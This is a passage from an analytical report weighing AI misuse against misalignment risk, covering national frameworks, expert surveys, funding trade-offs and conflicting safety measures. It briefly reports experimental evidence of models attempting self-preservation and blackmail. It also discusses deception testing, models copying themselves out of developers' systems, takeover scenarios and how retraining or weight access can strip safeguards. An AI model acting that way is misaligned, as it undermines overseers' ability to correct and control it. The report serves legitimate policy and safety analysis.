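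The order is probably weak evidence of how Korean experts, or even NAVER's own, rank the two risks. The company writes that it chose the two categories because many people express concern about them, and the evaluation criticises it for not citing research instead. The evaluation also criticises NAVER for leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons and for not dividing loss of control into more specific risks.

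Two American state laws cover both misalignment and misuse risks after a system's release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from a security policy centre in Geneva, reports that California's SB 53 makes companies report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control of a model and theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Stolen weights are mainly a misuse problem, because thieves could run the model without its safeguards. New York's RAISE Act also sets a deadline for notifying the authorities.

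Requiring reports of both kinds of incident does not show which one lawmakers consider worse, and two states' requirements do not establish the federal government's position. Britain's AI Security Institute tests both whether models can break into networks when told to and whether they attack without permission, but its results do not rank the two risks.

Countries agree most clearly on what developers should test. GCSP reports that the framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI requires developers to test for extreme capabilities before release, and sees a similar approach in European law and in the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an observation that the Shanghai laboratory's evaluations had moved closer to American ones, but also cites earlier research which found that Chinese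 laboratories acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities without yet systematically adopting them. These capabilities matter for both misuse and misalignment, so countries could share the tests and still rank the two risks differently.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda written jointly by international experts. Its chapter on control reports growing experimental evidence of behaviour such as attempted self-preservation and blackmail. The chapter also calls for research on how likely and how imminent loss of control is, so the experts evidently considered that question unsettled. A research agenda may include a problem because it is poorly understood as well as because it is dangerous.

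### Possible explanations for national differences

Some apparent differences may come from translation. TC260 uses three Chinese words for harmful use, which roughly mean mistaken use, abuse and malicious use, while English speakers often call all three "misuse". The term "loss of control" is more misleading. In version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to weapons, meaning that terrorists might obtain them. That is misuse, but anyone counting references to loss of control could easily mistake it for concern about misaligned AI.

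Politics affects which risks are listed. TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI include among the main risks content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A Chinese official might therefore consider a use of AI dangerous when an American would consider it free speech. Version 3.0 also lists a supply-chain risk from certain countries' export controls, which few foreign experts would regard as a flaw inherent in AI.

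Political control could make Chinese institutions worry about misalignment as well as misuse, since, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's. They think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and developers, partly because the first version led to domestic standards within months. That makes it less likely that the passages on loss of control are there only to impress foreign governments.

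Experts may also worry most about harms they see around them. O'Donovan and colleagues found some support for this in their sample, where 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men. Researchers in a country with a lot of online fraud might likewise name misuse more often. This is plausible, but it remains a guess without results by country, and fraud is common in rich countries too.

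Closeness to the leading AI companies could have the opposite effect, by exposing researchers to colleagues who expect AGI soon. The interviews fit this explanation, but the London survey is a poor test of it because its results for company researchers cover more than the few firms building the most advanced systems.

Expectations about AGI could explain much of the apparent difference between countries. In the London survey, believers in AGI were more likely to name existential risk or alignment, so a country with more believers would seem more worried about misalignment even if believers everywhere thought alike. O'Donovan and colleagues asked about both AGI and country of work, but their data included too few relevant answers from China to test this there. About 260 researchers in China answered the open question. If about half of them consider AGI inevitable, and 5% of those name existential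 risk or alignment, as believers did in the whole sample, only six or seven people would have given that answer.

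## Whether the more dangerous risk should get more effort

Surveys and forecasts mostly compare how dangerous misuse and misalignment are, or how much they worry people. A funder needs to know how much harm an extra dollar would prevent, which depends on how large the risk is, how easily it can be reduced and how much others are already doing about it. No published survey appears to have compared misuse and misalignment on all three.

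### What the next million dollars buys

The first precautions against a risk usually achieve the most, because people start with the cheapest and most obvious ones. The smaller of two risks can therefore deserve the next million dollars if few people have worked on it. The table shows an invented example for one country over ten years.

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths at current spending | 2,000 | 800 |
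| Current spending | $100 million | $5 million |
| Deaths prevented by doubling the spending | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths prevented by the next $1 million | 3 | 22 |

An extra million raises spending on misuse by 1%, or about 0.014 of a doubling, and prevents 0.15% (1 − 0.9^0.014) of 2,000 deaths, or 3. The same million raises spending on misalignment by 20%, or 0.26 of a doubling, and prevents 2.7% (1 − 0.9^0.26) of 800 deaths, or 22.

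Misalignment should get the next $1 million here, although it is less than half as dangerous. Its advantage shrinks as spending on it rises, and disappears at about $30 million. The advantage also depends on the two risks being equally tractable. If doubling the spending on misalignment prevented only 1% of the deaths, the next $1 million spent on it would save 2 lives, and misuse should get the money instead.

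The best use of the next $1 million can differ from the best division of the whole budget. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, a risk management standard, as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Under that rule, the full $105 million would be split into $75 million for misuse and $30 million for misalignment. But a funder who split only the new $1 million that way would give most of it to misuse and save about 9 lives instead of 22.

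Nobody has reliable figures for such a table. The Delphi panel's mitigation scenarios don't supply them, because they describe a package of unspecified precautions without estimating its cost.

### A survey of research priorities

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has come closest to asking experts where extra money would help. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area. They chose the fields they knew and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

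- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score out of 25. The table shows the ten highest scores. The last column is inferred from the areas' descriptions.

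| Research area | Promise | Relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what larger models will be able to do | 21.25 | Both |
| Testing models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 20.22 | Misuse |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | Mostly misalignment |
| Monitoring AI agents | 19.70 | Both |
| Testing models' hacking ability | 19.13 | Both |
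| Finding capabilities that earlier tests missed or models hid | 18.59 | Both |
| Measuring how AI agents treat one another | 18.35 | Both |
| Securing groups of interacting agents | 18.29 | Both |
| Estimating cyber threats from advanced models | 18.06 | Both |
| Managing conflicts between different values | 18.00 | Mostly misalignment |

Six of the ten areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities, by O'Brien and colleagues' count. Most of the ten are relevant to both misuse and misalignment. The two testing areas that come closest to separating the risks are those for weapons knowledge and deception, and their scores are almost identical. The survey therefore gives a funder no reason to favor either risk as a whole.

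Respondents rated work on measuring dangers much higher than work on removing them. Defending models against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) scored only 12.19. Among approaches to misalignment, having models debate each other in front of a human judge scored 14.35, and finding out what a model knows but does not reveal scored 13.81. The definition of tractability probably explains part of this difference, since a team can build a useful test in two years more easily than it can solve an open research problem. But a test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result, which may require the defences that scored lower.

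Some important areas scored low on tractability because $10 million would achieve little in them. Controlling access to model weights averaged 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and preventing models from copying themselves out of a developer's computers averaged 4.00 and 2.75. Access controls mainly keep out thieves, while preventing self-copying contains a misaligned system, so both misuse and misalignment involve expensive problems. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for the security work.

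The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of capability forecasting, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, capability forecasting would have dropped from first place to third. The organisers mainly recruited people who had published papers in the areas on the list, and these people may favour their own work. The survey was anonymous, so the organisers couldn't check for this.

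The score also doesn't measure how much harm each area would prevent. Someone could strongly agree that one area would significantly reduce the risk of 200 deaths and that another would significantly reduce the risk of extinction, and both would get a 5. An expert who ranks misalignment first because of extinction can't express that on this scale. The survey covered only technical research, so respondents couldn't choose better laws or institutions.

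### The case for misuse first

People who would prioritise misuse point out that its harm is closer and that many of the defences are already known. *Loss of alignment is not the high order bit for AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that deliberate harm will come first. It argues that any estimate of the existential risk from misalignment assumes that humanity has already dealt with deliberate harm. It adds that too little is invested in doing so.

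In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the risks to arrive in a similar order. According to The Free Press Journal's *Biological risks may soon follow*, he considers cyber risks already present, thinks biological ones "may soon follow", and adds that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". This is a prediction about timing, and his last remark suggests the gap may be short. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei earlier in the year calling biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", but he was comparing it with other kinds of misuse.

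The defences are clearest for biological attacks, because an attacker needs more than information. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that governments could now improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These steps would also work against attackers who don't use AI. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist interviewed by Robert Wiblin, considers stronger biological defences the most robust option and an underexplored one. He doubts that safeguards inside AI models will hold up in the long run.

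One objection is that the danger may be smaller than it looks. Successful biological attacks are extremely rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who runs a research organisation on long-term risks, gives a reason: "most people don't want to do terrorism". The few who do rarely have the necessary expertise, though AI could supply it.

A more serious objection is that the harm that comes first does not always need work first. Suppose catastrophic misuse becomes possible in three years and DNA screening takes one year to set up, while misalignment becomes dangerous in eight years and the research to prevent it takes ten. Screening could wait two years, but the alignment research should have started two years ago. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing how long each defence takes, as well as which harm comes first.

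### The case for misalignment first

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become able to do things people now assume it cannot. If so, researchers would have little time to learn how to align such systems, and they would have to learn it before the systems exist, because nobody might be able to correct a failure afterwards.

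Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a reason to think that precautions taken after an AI system's release could do more against misuse than against a sudden AI takeover. Misuse depends on people's motives, their access to AI and how closely others watch them, and society can still influence all three after release. But society could not, by assumption, stop a sufficiently powerful system once it set out to disempower humanity. The argument is weaker for a gradual takeover, in which people would have years to notice that they were handing over too much control.

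The IAPS survey offers some support for the claim that the technical problem takes years. Respondents rated two approaches to alignment higher for importance than for tractability. Extracting information that a model has but does not output got 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, and using weaker systems to help train ever more capable ones got 4.00 and 3.22. Eight or nine people rated each approach, more than rated most areas.

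The slowness of alignment research also weakens the case for giving it more money. If the research takes ten years and self-improving AI arrives in two, extra funding may produce a solution too late, and slowing AI development might be worth more. Someone who expects self-improving AI in ten years has a much better reason to fund the research now.

People could still use aligned systems disastrously, and this objection seems the hardest to answer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* contrasts this danger with the usual focus on alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a small group controlling the only aligned AGI could be more powerful than any government today, and they doubt that anyone can be trusted with that much power.

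Someone who puts misalignment first can reply that humanity must survive long enough to face the question of who will control aligned AI. That is a good reason to solve alignment at some point, but a weaker reason to neglect the question of control until then.

### The case for shared causes first

Other researchers would concentrate on measures that work whether a person or an AI system is behind the harm. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes treating misuse and misalignment both as threats from "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. Examples would include a terrorist group with AI agents and a company that broke the law under the direction of its own AI system. Ngo argues that most technical and governance work doesn't require knowing who is in charge of a coalition.

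Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want society to rely on many defences at once, with alignment as only one of them. They call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, "the most neglected component today" and want to make it central. In the Knight institute's essay, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest using AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying independent experts to report flaws. Repairing a hospital's software makes it harder for both criminals and misaligned agents to break in.

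They prefer this to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend nonproliferation against rogue actors, along with deterrence between states. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nuclear weapons could be controlled because they need enriched uranium, while AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, adds that once one developer reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls dramatically. Restrictions can therefore provide time to prepare, but not permanent safety.

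Resilience may not be as neglected as Kapoor and colleagues believe. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* supports their view, reporting that fewer philanthropists fund resilience than try to prevent the release of unsafe AI. But *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". Even 1% of that would be $250 million, about six times the $40 million that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, offered in 2025 for work in 21 technical areas. However, the committed money has not necessarily been spent, and some of the most useful measures depend on governments rather than donors.

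Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires legislatures, agencies and many local organisations to work together, and they don't think the US government is good at this. They argue that politicians are tempted to restrict AI companies partly because the president can impose restrictions alone. Resilience therefore looks less tractable than it would from a list of sensible precautions, at least in the United States.

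A deeper objection is that resilience works only while defenders can keep up. If AI soon improves itself until it is far more capable than people, as the AI Futures Project expects, repairing hospital software will not be enough. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously, but they report that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and that expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. This is reasonable evidence against full automation of AI research in the near future, but weaker evidence against partial automation, which METR believes has already sped up progress at Anthropic.

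Shared measures appeal to a funder who doesn't know which forecast is right, because they do some good either way. But they aren't a complete plan, because even a lot of resilience probably wouldn't give a powerful system better goals, and an evaluation that detects deception doesn't provide a way to train it away.

### Measures that help with one risk and worsen the other

Some measures reduce one risk but increase the other. The table draws mainly on arguments by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, and some of the effects it lists are inferences.

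| Measure | Effect on misalignment | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risk assessments before release | Can reveal deception | Can reveal help with weapons |
| Legal liability for AI harms | Gives companies a reason to be careful | The same |
| Stronger security for model weights | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Makes it harder to steal a model |
| Training models to follow instructions | Makes them easier to control | Also makes them more useful to attackers |
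| Publishing model weights | Helps outside safety researchers, but makes safe use harder to ensure | Lets anyone remove safeguards, but spreads power more widely |
| Limiting access to a few trusted users | Reduces unsupervised use, but also outside research | Keeps out most attackers, but concentrates power |

Training a model to follow instructions creates a central conflict in alignment work. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but helpfulness and honesty make a model a better assistant for everyone, including someone who wants to build a weapon. Only harmlessness hinders that person, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the inventors of constitutional AI, a training method, as acknowledging that it also makes harmful systems easier to train.

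Safety researchers also want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them after release. A corrigible system will let its developer remove an unwanted goal, but it may also let a thief or a dictator insert one. Similarly, a less independent system, with few goals of its own, is less likely to pursue the wrong ones but can't decide to resist a user with bad intentions.

Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders the most access to it. Anyone who can send a model messages can try to jailbreak it. Changing its behaviour through further training requires more access, which some companies sell as a service. Directly altering the model's internal activity requires the weights. Independent researchers need the weights to study how a model represents honesty or deception, and an attacker can use them to switch those representations on or off.

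ekr (2026) argues in *AI security policy* that open-weight models from trusted developers reduce the risk of malicious ones, because people who want to run a model on their own computers would otherwise have to trust whoever offered one.

Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a tension between controlling AI and distributing it, in which a measure that prevents one bad future can make another more likely. For example, allowing only governments and trusted companies to use the best models would keep those models from terrorists, but make it harder to resist a government that misused them. Ben_N (2026), in *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, suggests starting with physical chokepoints instead of broad limits on access. AI itself may have no bottleneck like uranium, but a biological attack still needs materials and equipment.

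Even the measures that scored highest in the IAPS survey could create other risks. One respondent worried that research on forecasting AI capabilities would also help developers build more dangerous systems. Others pointed out that tools for monitoring AI agents overlap with tools for watching people, and recommended that governments not directly control such monitoring.

### How large the conflicts are

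There is very little evidence on how large these conflicts are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion about alignment techniques "necessarily speculative". They examined only a few techniques and did not estimate how much risk each one adds or removes.

The experiments they cite measure how much a model helps an attacker, not how much of that help comes from alignment training. Two studies from 2024 compared people who planned a biological attack using only the internet with people who also had a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Tests that AI companies published in 2025 suggested that newer models were more helpful. To measure the effect of alignment training, researchers would need to give some participants a model before this training and others the same model afterwards.

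Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect fewer conflicts among social measures such as liability, outside risk assessments and slowing the race between companies. They consider this a substantial reason to favour such measures over narrow technical ones. However, the argument rests on the absence of obvious side effects, and a measure without side effects could still be a poor use of money if it achieved little. They admit that opinions vary on how well each measure works.

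For open weights, the size of the conflict depends on what other developers do. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If a company decides not to publish a model and a competitor publishes an equally capable one four months later, the decision has kept that capability from both attackers and independent safety researchers for four months. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends mostly on whether hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers used it to strengthen their defences.
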